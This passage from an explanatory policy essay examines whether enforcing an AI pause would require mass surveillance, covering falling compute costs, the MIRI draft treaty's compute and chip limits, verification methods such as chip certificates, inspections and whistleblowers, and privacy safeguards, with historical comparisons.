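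The other trend is that better algorithms get the same result from less computing. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. Carlsmith uses a later estimate of eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Suppose the leading developer pauses while a hidden project continues with a fraction *f* of its computing power. If the computing needed halves every *h* months, the project catches up after *t* months:

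$$t = h \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

| Hidden project's share of the leader's computing | If the need halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| **1%** | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| **0.1%** | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

If the eight-month trend and the fall in chip prices both continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in a little over five years. A pause would probably slow both trends. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if researchers have fewer chips for experiments, although AI systems that do research could speed up that improvement again. There is good evidence for the second premise, that training costs will keep falling, but how fast they would fall during a pause is very uncertain.

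### From data centres to home computers

Howard thought limits on computing were already impossible to enforce because people could train a model together over the internet. He quoted Yo Shavit, an AI policy expert, who warned that exhaustive enforcement through hardware would mean policing people's use of their own computers, which Shavit called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit proposed monitoring data centres instead, but Howard concluded that this would not be enough and that effective control would require bombing data centres and "global surveillance of all computers".

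According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret. If production of consumer devices were on track to double, as it would be by the mid-2030s at current growth, the plan suggests capping sales or redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. A redesign would require regulating a few manufacturers but not their customers. Similarly, the European Union lets anyone buy weaker versions of bomb ingredients without showing identification.

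But that estimate is reassuring only while the computing requirement stays high. If the requirement halved every eight months, training the same model after four years would take roughly 0.1% of the world's devices. That is still millions of machines, but no longer an impossible number. Plan A would also require companies to publish their research, so efficient methods would spread quickly unless regulators banned them.

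Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, accept much of the third premise. They would make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight H100 chips without monitoring. They argue that a limit set too low would hamper only a few people's projects, since nine of these chips cost at least $270,000, while a limit set too high could lead to human extinction.

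A limit like this would probably require little surveillance at first. Sellers could record who buys these expensive chips, and far fewer people buy them than buy decongestants. But an organiser could recruit several people to buy eight chips each, much as methamphetamine makers recruited people to buy decongestants, so officials would need to compare records from different sellers.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research, because people could study existing models and find more efficient ways to build new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit dangerous AI research too. A research ban would be much harder to enforce without intruding on people, since a new algorithm can start as a few pages of mathematics. Barnett thought that stopping progress on algorithms would take an unprecedented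 monitoring system and a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily consider free speech.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about bans within one country. Governments already prohibit some weapons research, and a serious law deters many people even if officials cannot catch everyone. International bans are harder, because the United States and China would each want to know that the other had no secret programme. To be highly confident that no such programme existed anywhere, governments would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary". The fourth premise therefore depends on how many violations a ban can tolerate, since deterrence could be enough to slow research down but not to prevent every violation.

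Brian Chau reached the fourth premise differently in From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*. He was attacking a 2023 proposal to license the most advanced models, and conceded that rules aimed at AI and hardware companies at least left out ordinary users. But he expected the state to gain control of those companies and make them censor or otherwise attack individuals. The title is wrong, because many supporters of regulation deny that it requires totalitarianism. His worry about companies is more reasonable, because governments already make pharmacies record buyers and use DNA suppliers to check customers. However, those duties cover only particular products and do not give the state general control over what people say.

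### Bostrom's case for mass surveillance

Most people in this debate mention mass surveillance as a warning, but Bostrom asked whether some technologies might justify it. He imagined a discovery that let anyone destroy a city with materials already in every home. If one person in a million wanted to use it and could not be deterred, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Punishment would come too late and the materials would be too common to control, so states would have to detect each attempt during preparation.

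Nick Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such surveillance might involve. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings as they arrived and flag anything suspicious to officers, who could send the police. If each tag cost about $140 a year to run, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output. The system would blur intimate parts of the body, and other officials and software would monitor the officers for abuse.

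Bostrom turned to mass surveillance only for threats whose ingredients are everywhere. He called restricting materials "a great way" to reduce some other threats. He also noted that a dangerous technology may at first require special equipment and training, so closer screening of a small group of experts could buy several years. Select agent rules apply the same idea. Advanced AI is now at a similar stage, because training it takes large data centres. It would come closer to the imagined discovery only if people could build catastrophic systems on ordinary computers.

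In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom concluded that there was a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh. He said almost nothing about the possible harms but warned readers not to infer that they were small. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that anyone arguing for more government should look for new dangers as well as new benefits. He had seen no data showing that individuals were becoming more destructive, and he thought that extreme but unlikely cases are a poor basis for policy.

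Hanson's objection weakens the case for building such a system now, but leaves open what to do if someone makes a discovery like the one Bostrom describes. Barnett accepts that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing one.

### Abuse, permanence and concentrated power

Barnett feared that distrust and corruption would outlast a pause. He cited East Germany, where political attitudes still differed from those in western Germany long after reunification. But East Germans had lived under a dictatorship for four decades, so the example is a poor guide to the effect of registering data centres.

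Plan A drew more specific objections. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, argues that the plan would make it technically trivial for governments to read nearly everything people ask AI systems to do. Plan A would stop companies from keeping some consumers' conversations, but most computing would fall outside the strictest protection. The critique calls this protection "a completely detachable part of the plan", because governments could drop it and keep the rest. One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan would still work with much more private computing.

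Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that the checks would catch governments cheating on the deal but not stop them from abusing their access. The AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the plan would let the public and other countries see the same things. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models supports the claim that the government already has great power over AI companies. But a power that officials must use case by case is easier to challenge than a permanent connection to every data centre.

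Alexander also points out that some monitoring of AI already exists. According to Astral Codex Ten, American rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to check their customers and to show that those customers check their own customers. AI companies also look at some users' conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to report a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company's leaders decided not to. This monitoring grew without an AI pause, but governments could still build on it if they later want to expand their powers.

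Carlsmith considers concentrated power the most serious danger of restraint. Within one country, a regulator can approve a new AI system without owning it, just as aviation officials certify aircraft without building them. But rival countries may have no neutral body that both sides trust with their secrets. They might then merge their AI projects, or a single dominant country might enforce the rules on everyone else. Either arrangement could be dangerous even if no one monitored the public.

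Unrestrained development could also concentrate power in one company or the government that controls it. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. But he does not claim to know whether restraint would concentrate power more than a race would.

Much of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence is close. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the energy writer Ramez Naam, who thinks Plan A violates at least the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. Naam also rejects the forecast that makes the plan seem necessary. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he would oppose the plan if he were confident AI was a normal technology, but would lean towards it if he were confident superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

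### Resilience as an alternative

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should prepare for the spread of dangerous AI abilities instead of trying to prevent it. They warn that restrictions would have to escalate. Export controls on chips would not stop people from downloading open-weight models, so officials would next want to restrict those models and then require approval for each new release. A breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat all these controls at once, leaving a country that had relied on them with few other defences.

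They would put more effort into fixing software flaws, testing the defences of hospitals and power grids, and screening DNA orders. These measures would help against attackers with or without AI. As evidence, they point out that automated tools for finding software flaws outperformed people for years, and that defenders used the same tools to improve security.

Resilience also involves some surveillance. DNA suppliers have to examine all their customers' orders to find a dangerous one. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorism after the invention of dynamite contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance. That surveillance grew because people were using a dangerous technology, so leaving a technology unrestricted can also lead to more monitoring. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals also address misuse by people better than the danger of an AI system that nobody can control.

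### The premises and the historical record

Each premise has at least one historical case in its favour and one against it:

| Premise | Case that supports it | Case that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| **1. General-purpose technology is hard to restrict selectively** | Encryption: the same cipher could protect a bank or an army | Chemical weapons: inspectors monitor ordinary factories without watching the public |
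| **2. The resources needed fall over time** | DNA synthesis: benchtop machines may let many laboratories print their own | Chemical warfare: an army still needs tonnes of gas |
| **3. A lasting ban must reach smaller users** | Methamphetamine: controls spread from drums of powder to packets of tablets | Encryption: the government loosened its controls instead |
| **4. Reaching them means monitoring ordinary people** | Cold medicine: shops log nearly every buyer | Bomb ingredients: a European ban leaves no lawful private purchases to record |
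| **5. Governments abuse the powers or keep them** | Drug enforcement: agencies used bulk telephone records for unrelated cases | Chemical plants: Congress let the vetting of workers lapse |

Methamphetamine control comes closest to fitting the whole argument, but only because households bought the controlled chemical directly. The early stages of an AI pause would look more like the controls on wholesale sales.

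The "must" in the third premise is too strong, because the US government accepted leaks in its encryption controls and later gave up most of those controls. The chemical weapons treaty likewise tolerates some risk of small violations.

Supporters of an AI pause may find evasion harder to accept than enforcers of past prohibitions did. American officials could tolerate foreigners using the encryption program PGP, but a government that believed one hidden AI project could kill everyone would have a much stronger reason to search for it. The historical cases may therefore understate the pressure to expand monitoring, especially if Yudkowsky and Soares's warnings persuade governments.

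### A pause of a few years and an indefinite ban

The falling threshold matters much more for a long pause than for a short one. On the estimates above, a hidden project with 1% of the leader's computing power would take about three to eight years to catch up. A two-year pause could therefore concentrate on large data centres, but a 20-year pause would have to tighten its limits repeatedly or stop algorithms from improving.

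Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, mainly by controlling computing power. He doubts this would work for decades, and he expects the first few years to be the most valuable for AI safety research. Barnett likewise thinks the benefits of a pause diminish as it gets longer, while its costs may grow. His warning about a police state applies only to a pause that lasts for decades.

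Barnett doubts that a short pause would stay short. In 2011 Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. An AI pause might last until companies could prove their systems safe, which he thinks could take decades. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. Belrose calculated that hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years. Officials might keep extending the pause to avoid that jump.

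The funding pause on virus research lasted about two years longer than officials had planned, and a wider, permanent funding ban followed in 2026. Barnett lists the pause among the moratoriums that ended quickly, but its history supports his warning more than he could have known in 2023. The moratorium on recombinant DNA did end quickly.

The draft treaty on superintelligence would last until AI development can proceed without the risks it describes, so it belongs with the indefinite bans. Plan A falls in between, with about ten years of slower development rather than a halt. Carlsmith also prefers to let development continue in stages, with a safety review before each one. This would reduce the pressure for a sudden restart, but the reviews and the monitoring behind them could continue as long as AI kept advancing. An expiry date would not prevent that, but legislators would have to vote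 to keep the monitoring.

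## How an AI pause could be verified, and how intrusive that would be

Governments that agreed to pause AI would each want evidence that the others had stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed ways to locate AI chips and find out how their owners were using them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and spying. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that Scher helped to write, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It turned many of these methods into legal articles.

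The verification methods that would reveal least about people and companies are mostly unfinished. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often replace them. A pause that began soon would therefore probably be more intrusive than one that began after several years of engineering work on these methods.

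### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft treaty measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and it also limits how many chips anyone may keep together without monitoring:

| | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Small training runs** | Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| **Medium training runs** | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval and monitoring |
| **Large training runs** | Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
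| **Further training of older models** | Above 10²³ | Banned |
| **Groups of chips** | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban on large runs would rule out models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training hard to break in secret. The time a training run takes is

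$$t = \frac{C}{n\,r\,u}$$

where *C* is the number of operations needed, *n* the number of chips, *r* the speed of each chip and *u* the share of that speed the run actually uses. With the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run uses half of that speed, 16 chips together manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. They would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. With higher-precision arithmetic and 40% use, they would need about five years.

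A large data centre could reach the banned level in under 12 days with 1,000 H100s, or in less than three hours with 100,000. Annual inspections like those at chemical plants would be useless there, so the treaty calls for continuous monitoring.

### Factories, sales and satellites

Tracking chips from the factory is the least intrusive measure because it mostly affects a few large companies. Under the draft treaty, monitors would follow each AI chip from manufacture through sale to installation in a declared data centre. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for these chips, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory they need. Monitors would learn the factories' capacity and customers, which competitors would like to know, but nothing about the people who use AI.

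Some of this could start now, because manufacturers already have sales records. China's own chip industry would have to cooperate too. Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Smugglers have taken an estimated 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, according to the treaty's notes.

Satellites and electricity records could reveal large undeclared data centres. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use about seven megawatts before cooling. According to the treaty's notes, satellite images are very useful for finding clusters of that size, less reliable for 1,000 chips and no help for 100. Officials would also have to check some innocent sites, such as aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power.

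Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Officials could find clusters that small from electricity records only by examining the records of millions of households, which can show when people are at home. The treaty does not propose this, and for the smallest clusters it relies mainly on compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. These methods involve investigating buyers and sellers, so finding small clusters is more intrusive than finding large ones even if the public's electricity use stays private.

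Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. A search for giant buildings could miss a project that used several ordinary-sized ones.

### Declarations and inspectors

Within 120 days of the draft treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every group of more than 16 H100s, listing the location, the type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners would have to account for broken chips until monitors certified their destruction.

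Governments could start collecting such declarations with existing technology. The register would describe companies and equipment, but it would also give a rival state a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspectors then have to check the declarations. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. One promising method is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but slow external ones. The group could still send text to users, but its external connections would be too slow for it to take part in a large training run. Inspectors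 could check this limit without reading any code.

The draft treaty would require much more access before a medium training run. The developer would have to show monitors all its code and training data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Because the data could include medical records, bank details or other personal information, access would be supervised and logged, and inspectors could not take data away. If monitors could not tell whether a group of chips was being used within the rules, the owner would have to switch it off.

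The treaty would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that monitors could mostly distinguish use from training. According to its notes, if AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control what people used models for, which would require more invasive monitoring. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies. Stopping this during a pause could require inspectors to read users' requests to AI systems, as well as monitor data centres.

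### How a chip record could keep a model secret

Developers could prove how much training they had done without handing over the model. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign certificates of their own work. A certificate could contain a fingerprint of the model, a short number calculated from the whole file. Any change to the model would change the fingerprint, and nobody could reconstruct the model from the fingerprint.

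Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s, which together perform about 8.6 × 10²² useful operations a day. In simplified form, its records for eight days might look like this:

| Days | Operations | Fingerprint at the start | Fingerprint at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 4** | 3.5 × 10²³ | None (new model) | 4821 |
| **5 to 8** | 3.5 × 10²³ | 4821 | 9057 |

The second period starts with the fingerprint that ended the first, so an inspector can tell that the company kept training the same model. The total is about 6.9 × 10²³ operations, which is below the treaty's limit. Four more days of training from fingerprint 9057 would bring it to just over 10²⁴ and break that limit. The inspector can work this out without seeing the model, the code or the data.

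The company could try to cheat by forging records, but each chip would sign its records with a secret key that the company could not read. The company could also leave out some of the work, but inspectors would expect the records to account for nearly all of the 192,000 hours of computing that 1,000 chips can do in eight days. Finally, it could alter the model slightly between the two periods to hide the connection, so inspectors would have to require every run to start from scratch or from a model already in the records.

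A company could also falsify its records of what its chips had done. To check them, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on computers that both sides had secured, and take away only a pass or fail result. Even accurate records would reveal how much the company trains and when, and they could not reveal undeclared chips.

Parts of this already exist. Developers have released a limited version of the certificates, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested related technology with Anthropic. But a hostile government would try much harder to break the chips' security than an ordinary hacker. According to Baker and colleagues, in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions of the relevant security features. Replacing four million H100s because of such a flaw would cost about $120 billion.

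Separate devices could avoid some of these problems, because engineers could attach them to existing chips. Taps could sample the data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether the chips were being used more heavily than the company claimed. These devices would be less precise, and a foreign government could hide spying equipment in them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

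Their methods cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They chose this scope partly because checking smaller users would be more intrusive and might extend to consumers' own computers.

### Interviews, informants and staff messages

A secret AI project would need staff, any of whom might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to a version of Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet staff regularly, so that a government could not easily stop staff from speaking. Interviewers could also look for inconsistencies in employees' answers. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

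These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group and keep its members under surveillance. That would get easier as AI took over more of the engineering, because fewer people would know about the project.

The draft treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on banned topics, monitor where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. It would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Interviewers would inevitably learn about the researchers themselves, and an intelligence agency might use an interview to recruit a spy.

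AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes even closer monitoring of the leading companies, which it calls "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside staff and use AI to search for violations. They could read staff messages, work logs and code, but not operate the company's systems. The article claims that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors would mainly need access to existing records.

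Whole-lab inspection could start without any technical breakthrough. AI Frontiers argues that the loss of secrecy would matter little because rival governments can already steal AI companies' secrets. That is a reasonable answer for trade secrets, but it does not address the privacy of staff. A researcher with relatives in China, for example, might have good reason to fear a Chinese official reading private messages. Inspection would be extremely intrusive for thousands of employees, but far less sweeping than monitoring the general public.

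### Limits on owning chips

Monitoring would spread beyond the AI industry if governments limited what private individuals could own. Under the draft treaty, anyone with more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility, though the owner could still use them over the internet. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals have that many. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to detect people accumulating more than 16 through small purchases. The treaty's notes apply these efforts to sales of more than one H100, so sellers would probably keep records of some buyers well below the limit.

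The limit would be hard to enforce fully. According to the notes, groups of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. The notes also allow two years to register all the groups the treaty covers.

The number of people affected depends on how much computing is dangerous. Suppose that better training methods let someone build with 10²³ operations what now takes 10²⁴. To make sure that an unmonitored owner would still need two years, officials would have to cut the limit on chips tenfold. After another tenfold improvement, they would have to cut it again:

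| Operations needed for a dangerous model | Chips that get there in two years | Cost at the H100's 2025 price | Likely owners just above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴** | 16 | $500,000 | Companies, universities and a few rich individuals |
| **10²³** | 1.6 | $50,000 | Small firms, research groups and serious hobbyists |
| **10²²** | 0.16 | $5,000 | People with powerful gaming computers |

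The treaty has no count of owners at each size, but its notes assume that the sizes of AI clusters follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters are much more common than large ones. The number of clusters with more than *x* chips is then

$$N(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

If α were 1, each tenfold cut in the limit would multiply the number of monitored clusters by ten, from 1,000 to 10,000 and then to 100,000. The last increase would probably be much bigger, because the limit would then cover gaming computers, which the data on AI clusters leave out. Officials might then want to keep track of millions of people's computers.

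One estimate is that the computing needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in about two years and a hundredfold in a little over four. By comparison, controls on methamphetamine ingredients took about 18 years to spread from wholesalers to shoppers.

According to the treaty's notes, governments probably could not monitor consumer computers, and trying to would be "certainly not morally desirable". The treaty bans research largely to keep the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI above what consumer computers can provide. In effect, governments would monitor researchers to avoid having to monitor everyone who owns a good computer.

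### Limits on research

The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover work on better AI chips and on methods for training a model across scattered sites. An international body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Restrictions on prohibited research would extend to funding, teaching and publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

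How many people this would affect depends on whom the authorities regard as able to break the rule. The treaty's notes give these rough estimates:

| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| **Researchers critical to the most advanced AI** | Hundreds |
| **Technical staff at the top AI companies** | 5,000 |
| **People who attend the top AI conferences** | 70,000 |
| **Employees of the main AI hardware companies** | 1 million |
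| **People with basic technical knowledge of AI** | Millions or tens of millions |

Monitoring 5,000 people would be a smaller task than vetting the 8,902 people on the American select agent register in 2024. But a new training method might come from someone outside the top companies, and according to the notes, a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to monitor many more people.

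Governments could pass such a ban without new technology, but nobody has shown that they could verify compliance. According to the treaty's notes, law and social disapproval would probably deter most researchers, who want to keep their jobs and stay out of trouble, and governments could begin with funding and publication.

The notes also cite American export controls and secrecy orders on encryption as existing legal tools. These precedents are weaker than they look, because the 1978 secrecy orders did not last and an appeals court later held that the First Amendment protects source code. An American ban on publishing AI research would probably face a serious challenge in court.

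Baker and colleagues mention the narrower option of restricting experiments on new training methods that need a lot of computing. Officials could enforce this partly through data centres, without policing what researchers write or teach. The restriction would miss methods that people could develop with little computing, but it would be much less intrusive.

### Where the historical comparisons fail

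Each measure resembles something that governments have already tried, but there are important differences:

| Measure | Nearest earlier design | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking chip production and sales** | Advance notices for exports of drug ingredients | A drug maker uses up a chemical, but an owner can use, resell or rent out a chip for years |
| **Satellites and power records** | Counting missile silos from space | A silo has one purpose, but a data centre looks much the same whatever it is computing |
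| **Declarations** | Chemical plants' annual reports | Chips are much easier to move than a chemical plant |
| **On-site inspectors** | Chemical inspections with managed access | Chemical inspectors usually leave within a day, but AI inspectors would stay |
| **Chip records** | Cryptographic DNA screening | A DNA supplier usually wants the system to work, but a government might try to break it |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Select agent workers' reports about colleagues | Those workers report within their own country, not to a rival power |
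| **Limits on owning chips** | European licences for bomb ingredients | The amount of chemical needed for a bomb stays about the same, but the number of chips needed for dangerous AI may fall |
| **Limits on research** | The 2014 funding pause | The government paid for most of the virus research, but companies pay for most advanced AI |

NIPP, an American defence policy institute, rejects the comparison with arms control more broadly. It argues that counting and capping, as arms control does with weapons, makes no sense for a general-purpose technology, because countries are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a weak objection to tracking chips, since the proposals would count some of those inputs. It is a stronger objection to limits on research, which would have to cover ideas that nobody can count.

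### Daley's objection

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a deal requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size and let monitors check it. Even modest records could reveal more than whether a country was complying. Chip records collected over time might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine the records with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them.

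Daley expects this to create a feedback loop:

1. A government fears spying, so it limits what inspectors can see.
2. The limits leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the deal in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Coe and Vaynman's model accounts for the problem that inspections meant to check compliance can also be used to spy. Daley adds that AI can make this problem worse by helping inspectors draw more conclusions from the same records and by helping cheats hide. Domestic politics can then keep raising the standard that verification must meet. During the nuclear test ban talks, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, and although people disagreed about how practical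 it was, opponents treated any chance of it as a reason to reject the ban.

One reply is to design checks that reveal as little as possible. A test that reports only pass or fail gives a rival much less to analyse than a full record of a company's work. Daley wants similar checks, limits on how long inspectors may keep data, and a way for the inspected country to verify how they handled it. He doubts that anyone has yet shown this can work against a hostile government, and notes that it would not restrict what spies learn elsewhere.

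Using several kinds of checks might also help, because no single one would have to be perfect. But more checks would give a rival more records to combine, which is part of Daley's worry. Governments would do better to choose a few checks that cover one another's gaps than to adopt every available method.

Both sides could also agree in advance on how much cheating they must be able to detect. Daley suggests that experts from both sides test the methods together before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, though it took them two decades. Opponents could still demand stricter detection later, but they would have to argue against published test results. This approach works only if leaders can tolerate a small violation, and those who fear extinction may not.

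Daley is concerned with secrets that governments keep from each other, but a similar loop could affect the public. An official who could not rule out a hidden group of 16 chips might ask for records of every chip sale, then for electricity data from private homes. A fixed standard of proof would protect citizens as well as governments.

### Safeguards in the proposals

The earlier prohibitions suggest several ways to restrain monitoring, and the draft treaty includes only some of them:

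| Safeguard | Earlier example | The draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Warrants** | American officials need one if the owner of a chemical plant refuses an inspection | No requirement |
| **Caps on inspections** | The same American law caps routine visits under a warrant | Up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country; no cap on routine monitoring |
| **Limits on reuse** | Police may use the cold medicine log only to enforce drug law | Inspectors may pass on only relevant information, but the United States and China receive everything the treaty body collects |
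| **Expiry dates** | The vetting of chemical workers ended when its law expired | Unlimited duration, with a review every three years |

The treaty leaves many details to later negotiation, and a country could require warrants under its own law, as the United States did for chemical inspections. But the country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours of a request for a challenge inspection, and that deadline might cause trouble. If a judge refused a warrant, the country could break the treaty by obeying its own courts. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this conflict by letting governments take their constitutional obligations into account.

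The United States and China would both have to approve every challenge inspection. This would prevent either from using inspections to harass the other, but it would also let either block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union's veto in the UN Security Council similarly protected it after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. If an inspection were blocked, the two countries would have to rely on their own spies, who have no duty to respect anyone's privacy.

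The protection against reuse of the collected information is the weakest. The treaty body could not withhold anything from the American and Chinese verification programmes, both of which would build on their countries' intelligence services. Those services could therefore use a researcher's interview or a company's records for ordinary espionage. A better treaty would send the programmes only the findings they needed and prohibit other uses, although outsiders would struggle to tell whether an intelligence agency had complied.

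Besides limiting checks to very large users, Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any use of technology that can disable chips remotely. They also think that governments probably cannot prevent dangerous uses of a given amount of computing indefinitely, so verification should buy time to prepare defences. An expiry date would fit that aim well, and would make governments show that they still needed the monitoring.

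Safeguards in national law would protect people unevenly, even between countries that had signed the same treaty. An American company could ask a judge to block a search and might win. A Chinese company or researcher would have much less chance of successfully challenging the state.
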